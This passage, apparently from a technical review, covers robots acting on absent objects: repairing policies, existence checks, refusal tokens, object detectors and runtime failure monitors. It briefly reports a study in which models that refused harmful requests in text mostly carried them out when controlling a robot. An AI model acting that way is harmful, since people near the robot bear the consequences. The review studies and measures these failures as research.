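| Arm carried nothing towards the destination | 38.0% | 20.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Gripper opened there with nothing to release | 16.0% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Task completed | 26.0% | 58.0% | 41.9% | 54.3% |

Choosing which actions to unlearn clearly mattered. A cruder method, which trains the policy away from all its actions in the hallucinated failures, raised hallucination to 84% in OpenVLA and 60% in π0.5 and eliminated nearly all successes.

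The rows also separate two problems that the overall rate combines. A gripper that closes on air may be badly aimed. The robot is acting as if it held something only if the arm then carries on with the task. In π0.5, that happened in 7.6% of rollouts before the repair, so most of its hallucinations went no further than the false grasp. A maker whose robot closes early and then tries again should check its aim before checking whether the model wrongly treats the object as held.

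After the repair, OpenVLA still hallucinated in 44% of rollouts, far too many for a robot near people. On average, SOUL preserved 89% of the behaviours that had been sound before, so the maker would have to repeat the earlier tests. The study covers only pick-and-place tasks and includes just 50 real-robot rollouts across both models, in which failures with hallucination fell by 22 percentage points.

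### Why an active feature need not be the cause

A feature that activates when the gripper closes on air could represent the mistaken grip, or it could represent the sight of a closed, empty gripper, which results from the mistake. Both explanations predict the same high $s$. If the second is correct, the policy has detected the failure but does not act on it, and suppressing the feature would remove useful information.

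In their work on replayed motions, Chen and colleagues compared π0.5's internal state with the states that ten different instructions would produce in the same scene. In 34 of 45 rollouts, the closest match was the state for the task that the arm had wrongly carried out. They describe this result as correlational.

They then replaced the internal state during a rollout with one from another task, without changing the real scene or instruction. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, and in none of 200 controls that kept the original state. This is much better evidence that the state influences the choice of target. The evidence is still limited because the arm never completed the other task and the new state included visual information from the other scene.

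An equivalent test for the grip would activate a suspected feature during a correct grasp and suppress it during a false one, without changing the image. If the feature causes the error, activating it should produce false grasps and suppressing it should prevent them. Suppressing randomly chosen features of similar strength would show whether the choice of feature matters.

SOUL is partly such a test, because it changes the features and the behaviour improves. When Lee and colleagues left out the step that strengthens success features, average hallucination still fell from 55.0% to 36.8%, close to the 33.5% of the full method. But retraining also changes many other computations, and their comparisons don't include randomly chosen features. The evidence that SOUL partly repairs the problem is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular feature causes it.

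### When the design limits what the model can do

The three barriers that Soh and Lim describe follow from the way many VLAs turn random numbers into motion, so better perception would not remove them.

The topological barrier arises when invalid motions separate groups of valid ones. For example, an arm may be able to pass to the left or right of a hot pan. Its model turns a random number $z$ into a path, and similar numbers produce similar paths. If some numbers lead left and others right, some in between must lead into the pan. When $z$ follows a standard normal distribution and the paths for $z$ between −0.1 and 0.1 hit the pan, the arm hits it about 8% of the time. A sharper switch between left and right reduces this rate, but not to zero as long as the paths change continuously with $z$ and the model uses both sides. Choosing left or right in a separate step before generating the path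 would avoid the problem.

The precision barrier affects tasks with little room for error. Suppose a robot must insert a plug to within a distance $\delta$ of the right position in two directions. If the model's motions are spread evenly over a wider area, halving $\delta$ divides the chance of success by four. To keep its success rate as $\delta$ shrinks, the model has to concentrate its motions more tightly around the correct one. Soh and Lim argue that this helps explain why methods that make repeated corrections, such as flow matching, do well at such tasks.

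The horizon barrier concerns long tasks. If making tea takes ten steps and the robot has at most a 95% chance of making progress at each, its chance of finishing is at most $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Checking the result between steps and planning again can help, but if the check is unreliable, repeating it gives a bad plan more chances to pass.

None of these barriers explains why a robot reaches for butter that someone has removed, since Soh and Lim assume that the task is possible. The first two might still make a robot grasp at empty air when the object is present. With two mugs side by side, an arm that mixes the two possible reaches could close its gripper between them. That motion isn't an action hallucination by Soh and Lim's definition, but the same reasoning applies. Imprecision could make a gripper close just short of a sponge, but it wouldn't explain why the arm then continues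 to the sink. Long tasks add more opportunities for each of these errors.

A maker can test for the topological problem by generating many motions from one recorded image with different random numbers. If the motions go to both mugs and sometimes to the gap between them, the action output is a likely cause. If nearly all the motions go to the same empty place, a remembered motion is a more likely cause.

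### From symptom to cause

Several causes can act together, so the table is a guide to which test to run first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| A written step names an object that nobody requested and the scene lacks | The planner invented it | Give the policy a correct step by hand |
| The arm goes to the same place whatever the instruction | The scene selects the motion | Request another object in the same scene, then give no instruction |
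| The arm goes to where the requested object stood in training | The instruction recalls a place | Request an object whose training place differs from the scene's usual target |
| The reach looks the same with and without the object | The object has little influence, or the policy is replaying a motion | Mask the object in a recorded image and compare the planned motions |
| The gripper closes short of a visible object, then tries again | Poor aim or precision | Measure the miss from several starting positions |
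| The empty gripper travels on to the destination | The policy continues as if it held the object | Remove the object just after a good grasp and see whether the arm goes back |
| The arm sometimes closes between two suitable objects | The action output blends two valid motions | Generate many motions from one image |

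## Making the robot check that the object exists before it moves

To keep its arm still when there is no butter, the robot needs an *existence check*, which confirms that the target is present before the arm moves towards it. A developer can prompt the planner to make the check, train the policy to refuse when the target is missing, give the model a "not found" action, or allow the arm to start only if a separate object detector finds the target.

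### Prompting the planner

Changing a prompt takes minutes and needs no new training data, and a planner can explain in words what is missing. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested planners on RoboAbstention, a set of 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. They took 1,250 images from five collections of robot data and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the objects in each image, plus some absent ones that would look out of place. They then used fixed rules and sentence templates to produce instructions in eight categories. The table shows how often six vision-language models abstained, on average.

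| Category | Example | Instructions | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in the scene | 1,250 | 41.3% |
| Ambiguous object | "Move the wooden block", with several blocks | 420 | 2.6% |
| Unclear intent | "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 12.0% |
| Personal preference | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 25.0% |
| Physically impossible | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | 9.3% |
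| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 | 17.9% |
| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 | 23.7% |
| Goal already met | "Turn off the monitor", which is off | 957 | 11.6% |

The models did best on missing objects, but they differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 75.2% of those instructions and GPT-5.4 on 10.4%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a planner built for robots, abstained on 31.7%. These rates could be lower in a real kitchen, where the missing object is usually something ordinary, like milk that has run out, rather than something unusual like a rubber duck. More reasoning lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate on missing objects, from 12.7% with reasoning off to 4.6% at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may help a model construct a workaround.

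A language model grouped the cases in which GPT-5.4 went ahead. In 430 of them, GPT-5.4 had an "invented target". For example, it described picking up a red card beside a box and handing it over, although there was no red card. In another 702, it treated an uncertain object as if the image had confirmed it.

Yeke and colleagues tested 1,000 of the instructions with a prompt that included a written policy on when to abstain and an example for each category. Overall abstention rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The policy alone raised abstention almost as much, to 90.8% and 88.3%.

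However, a planner that refused everything would score 100% on this benchmark, because every instruction in it is one the planner should refuse. The new prompt does include one example of a task the robot should carry out, picking up a blue sponge beside the sink. But neither the main results nor the appendix shows how often the prompted planners refused tasks they should have carried out. A maker therefore can't tell from the 93.6% whether the planner now checks the scene or just refuses more often.

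RoboAbstention also scores only written replies. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), which studies harmful requests rather than missing objects, gives a reason to test the whole robot. Models refused 73% to 84% of these requests in text, depending on the wording, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials, compared with 72% in text.

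### Training the policy to refuse

Prompting the planner does not fix a policy that starts moving no matter what instruction it receives. Jang and colleagues measured this behavior in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. They tested each of six trained policies from 200 starting states, changing only the instruction.

With an empty instruction, all six policies moved in every rollout. Five completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of rollouts. π0.5 had the highest rate and most often put the bowl on the plate. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5% of rollouts, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200.

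Two versions of GR00T N1.7 also received instructions for impossible actions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Both moved in every rollout, and they completed some available task in 61.0% and 73.0% of rollouts. One version also received instructions that named absent objects, such as "turn on the television". It moved every time and completed a task in 63.5% of rollouts. When the instruction named a different task that was possible in the scene, the two versions completed it in 92.0% and 96.0% of rollouts. The instruction therefore determined which task these policies did, but they started moving whether or not they could carry it out.

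Jang and colleagues then tried three ways to stop the unwanted starts. They first put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. This never kept any of the six policies still, and it cut SmolVLA's success on valid instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. Hou and colleagues added a request to check the premises, with similarly mixed effects. Even if such a sentence works on a planner, a policy may turn it into motion like any other text.

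The second method was a gate outside the policy. It computes the first chunk of motion twice, once with the instruction and once with an empty one, and holds the arm still if

$$d(A_{\text{instruction}}, A_{\text{empty}}) \le \tau.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two chunks. The threshold $\tau$ is set so that 95% of the differences caused by random numbers alone fall below it. For five of the policies, the gate kept the arm still in 96% to 100% of rollouts with empty, vague or nonsense instructions, and blocked at most 5% of valid instructions. For π0.5, it blocked 22% of valid instructions and let 34% of the nonsense ones through.

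Jang and colleagues didn't test the gate on instructions that name absent objects. It may well fail on them, because it measures whether the words change the motion, and "Turn on the television" could change the motion a great deal even when there is no television.

The third method, no-action fine-tuning, trained GR00T N1.7 further with 15% of the instructions replaced by empty text, vague sentences or random letters, for which the correct response was to hold still. The policies trained this way, using three random seeds, never completed a task and almost never touched anything in 1,800 rollouts with empty, vague or nonsense instructions. Their success rates on valid instructions were between 91.5% and 95.0%, compared with 92.5% for a policy trained without the replacements.

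The policies were less reliable at keeping the arm in place. Small motions added up over a rollout, and two of the three policies often drifted by 5 centimetres or more. The training also didn't help with absent objects. All three policies started acting every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of rollouts, about as often as the policy without this training. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, but not to check whether the television was there.

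### Training with absent objects

The obvious next step is to include instructions that name absent objects in the training data. *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) did this with a method called Instruct-Verify-and-Act, which trained LLARVA, a VLA that can output text as well as motion, on 800 episodes for each simulated task.

About 20% of the episodes contained an absurd request, such as opening an elephant in a scene with a drawer. The correct response was to report that there was no elephant and stop. In another 65%, a tenth of the steps had an instruction that named a plausible object missing from the scene. If the instruction was to close a safe and the scene had only a jar, the model learned to reply that it saw no safe and ask whether the person meant the jar.

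In tests on nine tasks, the model detected all the plausible false premises and nearly all the absurd ones. For the absurd ones, the paper's text reports 97.78%, but the figures in its results table average 95.6%. The original LLARVA detected none of either kind, which is unsurprising because it was trained only on valid instructions.

The new model completed 42.67% of valid tasks and the original 38.67%. Hsieh and colleagues call this a "slight drop", although the new model's figure is higher. With 25 attempts per task and one random seed, the difference could easily be chance. The change also varied by task. Success at sweeping dirt into a dustpan rose from 60% to 88%, while success at putting money in a safe fell from 40% to 28%.

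These numbers don't give a false refusal rate, because more than half of the valid attempts failed and the results don't separate refusals from failed movements. If some tasks became easier for the arm, the gains on those tasks could have hidden an increase in refusals on others.

A second weakness is that the false premises came from changing the words while leaving the usual object in the scene. The model could have learned that the word "safe" never goes with the jar scene, without learning to look for a safe. Testing it with the jar removed would distinguish the two. The concern is realistic, because Yang and colleagues' first check recognised the scenes instead of comparing them with the instruction. Hsieh and colleagues also tested only in simulation, with short instructions and few other objects.

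Training the policy to make this check is still a good option because the network that will move the arm receives both the image and the instruction. It needs no second model and can ask a question before it acts. But the maker has to choose training examples that the policy can solve only by looking at the image. The same kitchen should appear with and without the butter under the same instruction, and some images should have the butter hidden behind the milk. Each retrained version also needs its own tests, because Jang and colleagues' results varied so much with the random seed.

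### Adding a "not found" action

With a dedicated output for refusal, the software can log and count refusals and use them to trigger a stop. Stillness alone is ambiguous, because a stationary arm might be refusing, waiting or stuck.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, gave a vision-language model two special tokens, one that passes a goal to the policy and one that rejects the instruction and stops the motion. They compared this design with a system in which GPT-4o checked instructions before an ordinary policy acted on them. Each simulated test began with an instruction the robot should reject, such as one naming an absent object, and continued with five valid tasks in unfamiliar wording.

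After a bad instruction, RationalVLA completed the first valid task in 74.3% of tests, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4o paired with the ordinary policy. This lead is weak evidence for the reject token, because the score counts only the tasks after the rejection. RationalVLA was also ahead when no bad instruction came first, completing the first task in 80.9% of tests, compared with 65.2% for the ordinary policy. That earlier lead came from handling the unfamiliar wording better. The bad instruction and any false refusals together seem to have lowered the GPT-4o system's score by only about one percentage point.

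The tests on a physical arm have the same problem. After a bad instruction, such as one to lift a watermelon that wasn't there, RationalVLA completed the next task in 80.0% of attempts and GPT-4o with its policy in 8.3%. But the gap was nearly as wide on valid instructions alone, at 85.0% and 16.7%. These results therefore give a maker whose policy already follows its owner's instructions well little reason to prefer a reject token to a separate checker.

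Letting the model refuse an instruction also lets it give up too soon. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in navigation through three-dimensional scans of buildings. The researchers paired each valid instruction with a false one that named a plausible object missing from the same room. A detector searched every view of the room to confirm that the object was absent. People then checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2% of those.

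Su and colleagues added a "not found" action to DUET, an existing navigation model, and trained it to imitate example searches. There are many reasonable ways to search a room, and the examples don't clearly mark when a search is complete. DUET often stopped early. On average, its route brought only 69.5% of the room's objects into view, so the missing plate could have been among the rest.

To discourage this, Su and colleagues score the search as well as the answer. An agent scores zero unless it reaches the right room and gives the right answer. If it does both, its score is

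$$C \times \min\left(\frac{p}{\ell}, \frac{\ell}{p}\right),$$

where $C$ is the share of the room's objects it brought into view, $p$ is the length of its search and $\ell$ the length of a reference search. Suppose an agent correctly answers "not found" after half the reference distance, with 60% of the objects seen. It scores $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. Wandering for twice the reference distance costs as much as stopping halfway. DUET averaged 4.2% and the best system 6.1%, so this problem was far from solved.

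### Using a separate detector

An object detector is a good candidate for this check because it doesn't have the policy's memorised motions. It takes an image and an object's name, and returns the matching regions, each with a confidence score. The robot's maker can set a threshold on that score and test that threshold without moving the arm.

*SAM 3*, a model from Meta that Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe, is particularly suited to the job because it separates whether an object is present from where it is. A dedicated token estimates the probability that the named thing is anywhere in the image. The score for each candidate region $i$ is then

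$$s_i = P(\text{present}) \times P(i \text{ matches} \mid \text{present}).$$

If the presence probability for "mug" is 0.1, even a region that matches perfectly scores only 0.1. Carion and colleagues also trained the model on names that might seem to fit an image but don't, and found that this improved detection. SAM 3 processes an image in 30 milliseconds on a powerful data-centre chip, so the check need not noticeably delay a reach.

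The same design can also make the robot miss a visible object. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found that the model can locate a camouflaged object while its presence score suppresses the detection. A white mug on a white counter might cause the same error, and the robot would then refuse to pour.

Whether a detector identifies an object correctly can also depend on which other names are in the query. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested searches for people in woodland. When the query contained only "person", some detectors marked belongings as people. Adding names for the belongings greatly reduced these errors in two detectors, perhaps because the objects now had a better label. But the added names could make another detector miss a real person. In a kitchen, adding "cheese" to the query might stop the detector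 from labelling cheese as butter, or might make it miss the butter. A maker should therefore test the exact list of names the robot will use.

A small missing part is probably even harder to detect than a missing object, since a kettle without a spout still looks very much like a kettle. But a robot that lifts a pan by its handle needs to check that the handle is there. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited 452 photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a kettle's spout or a mug's handle. They then ran three detectors on the original and edited images to look for the part. When the threshold for the best detector, OWLv2, was set to accept 95% of the parts that were present, it rejected only about 11% of those that were missing.

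Nine vision-language models released in 2026 noticed between 40% and 70% of the missing parts in the same images, while human annotators noticed 98%. Luo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated detector report that the part was "not detected". On average, the models noticed 50.6% of missing parts without the report, 57.7% when it came before the question, and 66.1% when it came after their first answer. Even then, between 44% and 85% of each model's original errors remained.

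If a robot combines a detector with a planner and the planner makes the final decision, it may ignore a correct warning from the detector. Ordinary software can instead block the motion whenever the detector score is too low, whatever the planner outputs. But the software will then also block the robot when the detector misses an object that is there. Luo and colleagues gave their simulated report only when the part was really missing, so the experiment doesn't show how often a planner would correctly overrule a false report.

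### Hidden or absent

A robot can confirm that there is a mug in the kitchen from one clear view of it, but a single view of the counter can't rule one out, because the mug may be behind the toaster or in the cupboard. A "not found" result is stronger evidence when the robot has seen more of the kitchen and when it recognises the object more reliably.

Let $q$ be the probability, before looking, that the object is in the kitchen. Let $c$ be the chance that, if it is there, it lies somewhere the robot has looked, and $r$ the chance that the detector recognises it in that case. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the object is in the kitchen is

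$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{q(1-cr)}{1-qcr}.$$

For the invented kitchen robot, 980 of every 1,000 commands name an object that is in the kitchen, so $q$ is 0.98. Suppose one look at the counter covers 70% of the likely places and the detector recognises 95% of the objects in view. If the detector finds nothing, there is still a 94% chance that the object is in the kitchen. If the robot looks everywhere and still finds nothing, the chance is 71%. After a full search, the chance falls below 5% only if the detector misses no more than about one object in 1,000.

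The figures are so high because most of the robot's commands are valid. The figure for the milk would be much lower if the robot had seen someone throw away the empty carton. Another look helps only if it could reveal something new. Ten more images from the same angle won't reveal a mug behind the toaster, but moving the camera 30 centimetres to the side might.

Su and colleagues' results show that deciding whether the object is there remains difficult even with a wider search. Their own system, ROAM, uses a trained navigator to reach the room. A language model then chooses where to look, using a detector and estimates of the open space in each direction. With GPT-4o, ROAM brought 82.8% of the room's objects into view. It reached the right room in 62.6% of episodes, and in 41.4% it also decided correctly whether the object was there.

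Once it had reached the room, ROAM was right about two-thirds of the time, while DUET was right 63% of the time despite seeing less of the room. Since half the instructions were false, an agent that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better, but in these tests seeing more of the room improved the final decision only slightly.

Su and colleagues also examined valid instructions to which a version of ROAM using GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "not found". In 55.7% of these errors, the agent had failed to reach the right room, much as a kitchen robot might search the wrong cupboard. Another 31.0% came from uncertainty in recognising the object, and 13.3% from poor control of the search. A better detector would therefore not have fixed most of these errors.

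### When to search

People often misremember where they left things. Su and colleagues cite a memory experiment in which people gave the wrong location about once in seven trials. If the owner asks for the butter on the counter and it is in the fridge, a robot that only refuses is right that the butter isn't on the counter, but it doesn't help the owner much.

RoboAbstention is inconsistent in how it scores proposals to search for a missing object. Yeke and colleagues list as failures 287 replies in which GPT-5.4 proposed to search and then act, including a plan to scan the desk for a missing note and pick it up once found. But they instructed the model that scored the replies to count an offer to scan the area for an unseen mug as abstention. Two nearly identical proposals could therefore receive opposite scores.

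A robot's safety depends largely on whether it can begin a grasp before its search succeeds. "Find the note, then pick it up" is a sensible plan if software blocks the second step until a detector has found the note. Otherwise, the policy may try to pick up a note that isn't there and close the gripper on the bare desk.

The robot should search when the object is likely to be nearby and looking for it is safe. Moving a camera is usually the best start, because the robot can find a mug behind the toaster without touching anything. Opening the fridge to look for milk is also reasonable. The robot should ask the owner instead of reaching blindly behind a row of glasses, or searching at length for scissors that the owner may remember taking upstairs.

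The timing of the search also matters. A robot about to pour boiling water should find the mug before it lifts the kettle. If it lifts the kettle first and the mug is missing, it has to search while holding boiling water or put the kettle down again near people.

A search needs a limit, such as a list of places or a maximum time, or the robot could keep looking indefinitely for milk that has run out. When it stops, it should report where it looked. "I can't find the milk on the counter or in the fridge" is more accurate than "there is no milk", and it lets the owner point out the bag by the door. If the owner names another object instead, the robot should check for that one too.

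### Connecting the check to the motion

The arm may not go to the butter even if the check finds it. An existence check would have passed every attempt in which Zhang and colleagues' policies reached for an object's old position while the object was elsewhere in the scene. A stricter check would compare the object's detected position with the end of the planned motion and block the reach if the two are too far apart. This requires a reliable estimate of where the motion will end, which may be hard to get when the policy predicts only a short chunk of the motion at a time.

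When a robot uses a planner, it has to check the objects in every step of the plan, not just those in the owner's instruction, because the plan may include a nonexistent object that the owner never mentioned.

The detector's result can also go out of date if somebody takes the butter before the gripper arrives. Jang and colleagues' gate can't simply run again later in the task. In one of the GR00T policies, 11.1% of pairs of different valid instructions produced motions too similar for the gate to distinguish at the start. By step 75, when the gripper had usually touched something, the share was 94.6%, so the gate would have stopped valid tasks too. A detector can run again before each chunk, but by then the arm may be blocking the view, so the image may look the same whether the butter is under the gripper or gone.

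## Detecting a false action while it is under way

The butter can disappear after the robot has found it, or the arm can head for an empty shelf while the butter is in plain view elsewhere. A *runtime monitor* is a program that watches a rollout and raises an alarm when the rollout appears to be failing. To help against absent-object actions, it must raise the alarm before the arm does harm, without also raising it for sound reaches.

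### What a monitor can read

Most monitors turn some signal into a score that should rise when a rollout goes wrong. Each of the usual signals could fail to detect that a robot is reaching for an object that is not there.

| Signal | What raises the score | Why an absent object may not raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's internal activations | A pattern that accompanied failures in earlier rollouts | The earlier failures may not include missing objects |
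| Disagreement among sampled actions | Different random numbers produce different motions | A remembered motion comes out much the same every time |
| Novelty of the image | The image differs from those in successful rollouts | A counter without butter can look ordinary |
| A second vision-language model's judgement | The model classifies the video as a failing attempt | The reach looks like the start of any other reach |
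| Predicted outcomes | A forecast of the planned motion's result resembles a failure | The forecasting model may have learned only from scenes with the object |
| Gripper width, motor current and weight | The readings match those of an empty gripper | The readings change only once the gripper closes |

Measuring disagreement slows the policy, which has to compute several motions for each one the robot carries out. According to *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a monitor that reads internal activations, computing ten motions instead of one made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower.

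Novelty is easier to measure but often harmless, as when the robot sees a new tablecloth. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested one novelty monitor on π0.5 in simulation, using ROC-AUC, the chance that a failed rollout gets a higher score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%. The monitor's ROC-AUC was 88.1% on tasks from its training data but 66.7% on other tasks.

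A vision-language model can describe what has gone wrong, but it may take too long. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model with a small monitor of internal activations. The vision-language model took 2.343 seconds per step, and the monitor took 0.001 seconds. The monitor also had a higher *balanced accuracy*, at 84.3% compared with 71.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it does not flag.

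Alarms can also come late because of how the monitoring model is prompted. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a vision-language model to report a failure only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time. This rule avoids false alarms, because a slow robot halfway through a task can look much like a stuck one. But it could also let a robot move an empty gripper a long way before the model reports a failure.

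### How SAFE works

SAFE starts with rollouts that people or a simulator have labelled as successes or failures. Nobody has to mark when a failure began. Whenever the policy computes a new chunk of motion, SAFE combines the numbers in the model's last layer into one vector, $e_t$.

A *probe*, a network of only one or two layers, converts this vector into a value between 0 and 1. In one version, the failure score is the running total of these values:

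$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Here $g$ is the probe's raw output, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the scores for failed rollouts and lowers them for successful ones. A second version uses an LSTM, a small network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 directly.

The method depends on failures in different tasks having something in common inside the policy. In a two-dimensional plot of π0-FAST's internal vectors, those from failing rollouts gathered in the same region, whatever the task. In one rollout, the vectors moved into that region around the time the robot dropped a pot.

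SAFE raises an alarm when $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $\delta_t$ that changes over the rollout. If the score normally rises from 0.1 to 0.4 during a successful reach, a fixed threshold would have to be above 0.4 to avoid a false alarm at the end, and it would then miss a suspicious score of 0.3 in the first second.

Across four combinations of policy and simulator, the running-total version of SAFE had an average ROC-AUC of 78.0% on tasks outside its training data, compared with 73.9% for the best competing method. SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each policy computation because it uses numbers the policy has already produced.

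### Setting the threshold from 19 successful runs

SAFE sets its threshold by *conformal prediction*, which uses past examples to limit one stated error rate. Suppose the kitchen robot's maker records 19 new successful rollouts and notes the highest failure score in each. The threshold is the largest of these 19 scores.

If the next successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among all 20. The rollout raises a false alarm only if it ranks first, which happens at most 5% of the time.

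For $n$ calibration runs and a permitted false alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the highest scores, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 19 for either 18 or 19 successful runs. Eighteen runs provide no nineteenth score, so a 5% limit requires at least 19 runs. A 1% limit requires at least 99.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the maker might have collected. A set that happens to contain only low scores makes the threshold too strict. The chance that the actual false alarm rate exceeds 10% is $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%.

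*Functional* conformal prediction applies the same idea to a whole curve of scores. The maker uses some successful runs to calculate the average score $\mu_t$ at each moment, and the rest to measure how far a successful run typically rises above that average at its worst moment. The threshold is $\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t$, where $h_t$ is the margin needed for the required share of successful runs to stay within the threshold from start to finish.

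Using each run's worst moment keeps false alarms from accumulating across checks. If a maker instead allowed a 5% false alarm rate at each of eight independent checks, about 34% of successful reaches would set off an alarm.

None of this limits how many failures the monitor misses, because the calculation includes no failed runs. A monitor that always output 0.2 would meet the 5% false-alarm limit, because no successful run would exceed the threshold, but it would also catch no failures. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulated tests, monitors that raised false alarms in 5% of successful rollouts still missed 23% to 67% of the failures.

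A maker could limit misses in the same way by collecting 19 rollouts with the object removed, noting the highest score in each before the gripper closes, and setting the threshold at the lowest of those 19 scores. A new run with the object removed, under the same conditions, would then go undetected at most 5% of the time. But this threshold doesn't limit false alarms, and one threshold can meet both limits only if the scores for sound and false reaches hardly overlap.

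### When conditions change

The 5% limit also assumes that the robot's future runs resemble the calibration runs. If the family buys a patterned tablecloth or someone phrases a request unusually, the scores of successful reaches may shift, and the limit may no longer hold. SAFE's experiments do not fully meet this assumption, because they calibrate the threshold on familiar tasks and test it on unfamiliar ones.

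In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for such changes. They added distracting objects to scenes, reworded instructions, ran the policy under these conditions, and used the new rollouts for training and calibration. They then tested the monitor on larger changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting.

F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On a real robot running π0, SAFECAST raised SAFE's average F1 from 0.41 to 0.54. For π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81.

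Raising an alarm in every rollout would have given an F1 of 0.73 for π0 and 0.77 for π0-FAST, because more than half of the rollouts failed. Neither monitor beat that score for π0. At the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, SAFE's F1 for π0 was only 0.15, so it must have missed most of the failures. SAFECAST's F1 was 0.24.

Adding rollouts with a wider range of changed scenes and instructions generally gave worse results than adding only rollouts with distracting objects and reworded instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee for arbitrary changes.

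### Other ways to build the monitor

Failed rollouts take time to collect and can break things, so it would help to do without them. Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress probe learns only from successes. It is a single linear formula that estimates from π0.5's internal activations how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The failure score is the difference between this estimate and the share that should remain according to the clock:

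$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

Here $\hat\zeta_t$ is the probe's estimate and $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs last ten seconds on average, half the task should remain after five seconds. An estimate of 0.8 at that point gives a score of 0.3.

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) addresses a different weakness in SAFE, which treats every moment of a failed rollout as a failure during training, including the normal start. FailureSpot's monitor first learns from rough signals in the motion commands, such as very small movements or consecutive chunks that contradict each other. A person then marks when the failure began in the rollouts the monitor is least certain about, which were 15% of those from the three training tasks, or about 22 of 150.

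*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores, one from a detector that assesses the current camera images and one from a predictor that forecasts, in compressed form, how the scene will look after the robot's next commands. The predictor does use the commands, since its balanced accuracy fell from 76.4% to 66.5% when the researchers substituted commands from another rollout of the same task.

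Each of these papers compares its monitor with SAFE. The table gives the results for SAFE's running-total version where the papers separate the two.

| Monitor | Training data | Result | SAFE in the same test | Added computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Labelled successes and failures | 78.0% ROC-AUC on new tasks | | Under 1 ms |
| Progress Probes | Successes only | 90.0% ROC-AUC on new tasks | 89.6% | 0.03 ms |
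| FailureSpot | Unlabelled motion, plus a few rollouts with the start of failure marked | 90.5% ROC-AUC for single moments on new tasks, with π0 | 76.6% | Not reported |
| SAFECAST | Labelled successes and failures, some in changed conditions | F1 of 0.54 on a real robot, with π0 | 0.41 | Not reported, but it uses the same kind of probe as SAFE |
| ReAP | Labelled successes and failures | 67.7% balanced accuracy on new tasks, with OpenVLA | 65.3% | 10 ms for the detector, 14 ms for the predictor |

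The rows can't be used to rank the monitors, because the policies, tasks and measures differ. Even with the same policy, OpenVLA, on new LIBERO tasks, SAFE had a ROC-AUC of 73.5% in its original paper but 54.5%, little better than guessing, in Ma and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Ma and colleagues trained it on three tasks, compared with seven in the original paper.

FailureSpot's performance also depends on the policy. Its large advantage with π0 disappeared with OpenVLA, where its ROC-AUC for single moments was 63.0% and SAFE's was 64.7%. Ma and colleagues suggest this is partly because OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, which leaves no overlapping chunks to compare.

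Results on real robots are less consistent. Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe distinguished failing moments from normal ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.92 when the robot had to move an open bag of candy, but only 0.26 when it had to pour coffee beans. They suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the policy's activations much. Each task had 20 rollouts, so chance may also have strongly affected the scores. The probe scored 0.84 on the coffee task when they left that task out of the training data.

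These monitors may succeed partly because their scores track elapsed time. Failed rollouts often run until the time limit, and both SAFE's running total and the progress score tend to rise the longer a rollout lasts. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the robot took longer than usual would therefore catch many failures without reading any activations. The main comparisons in these papers don't include such a baseline, so they don't show how much the activations add.

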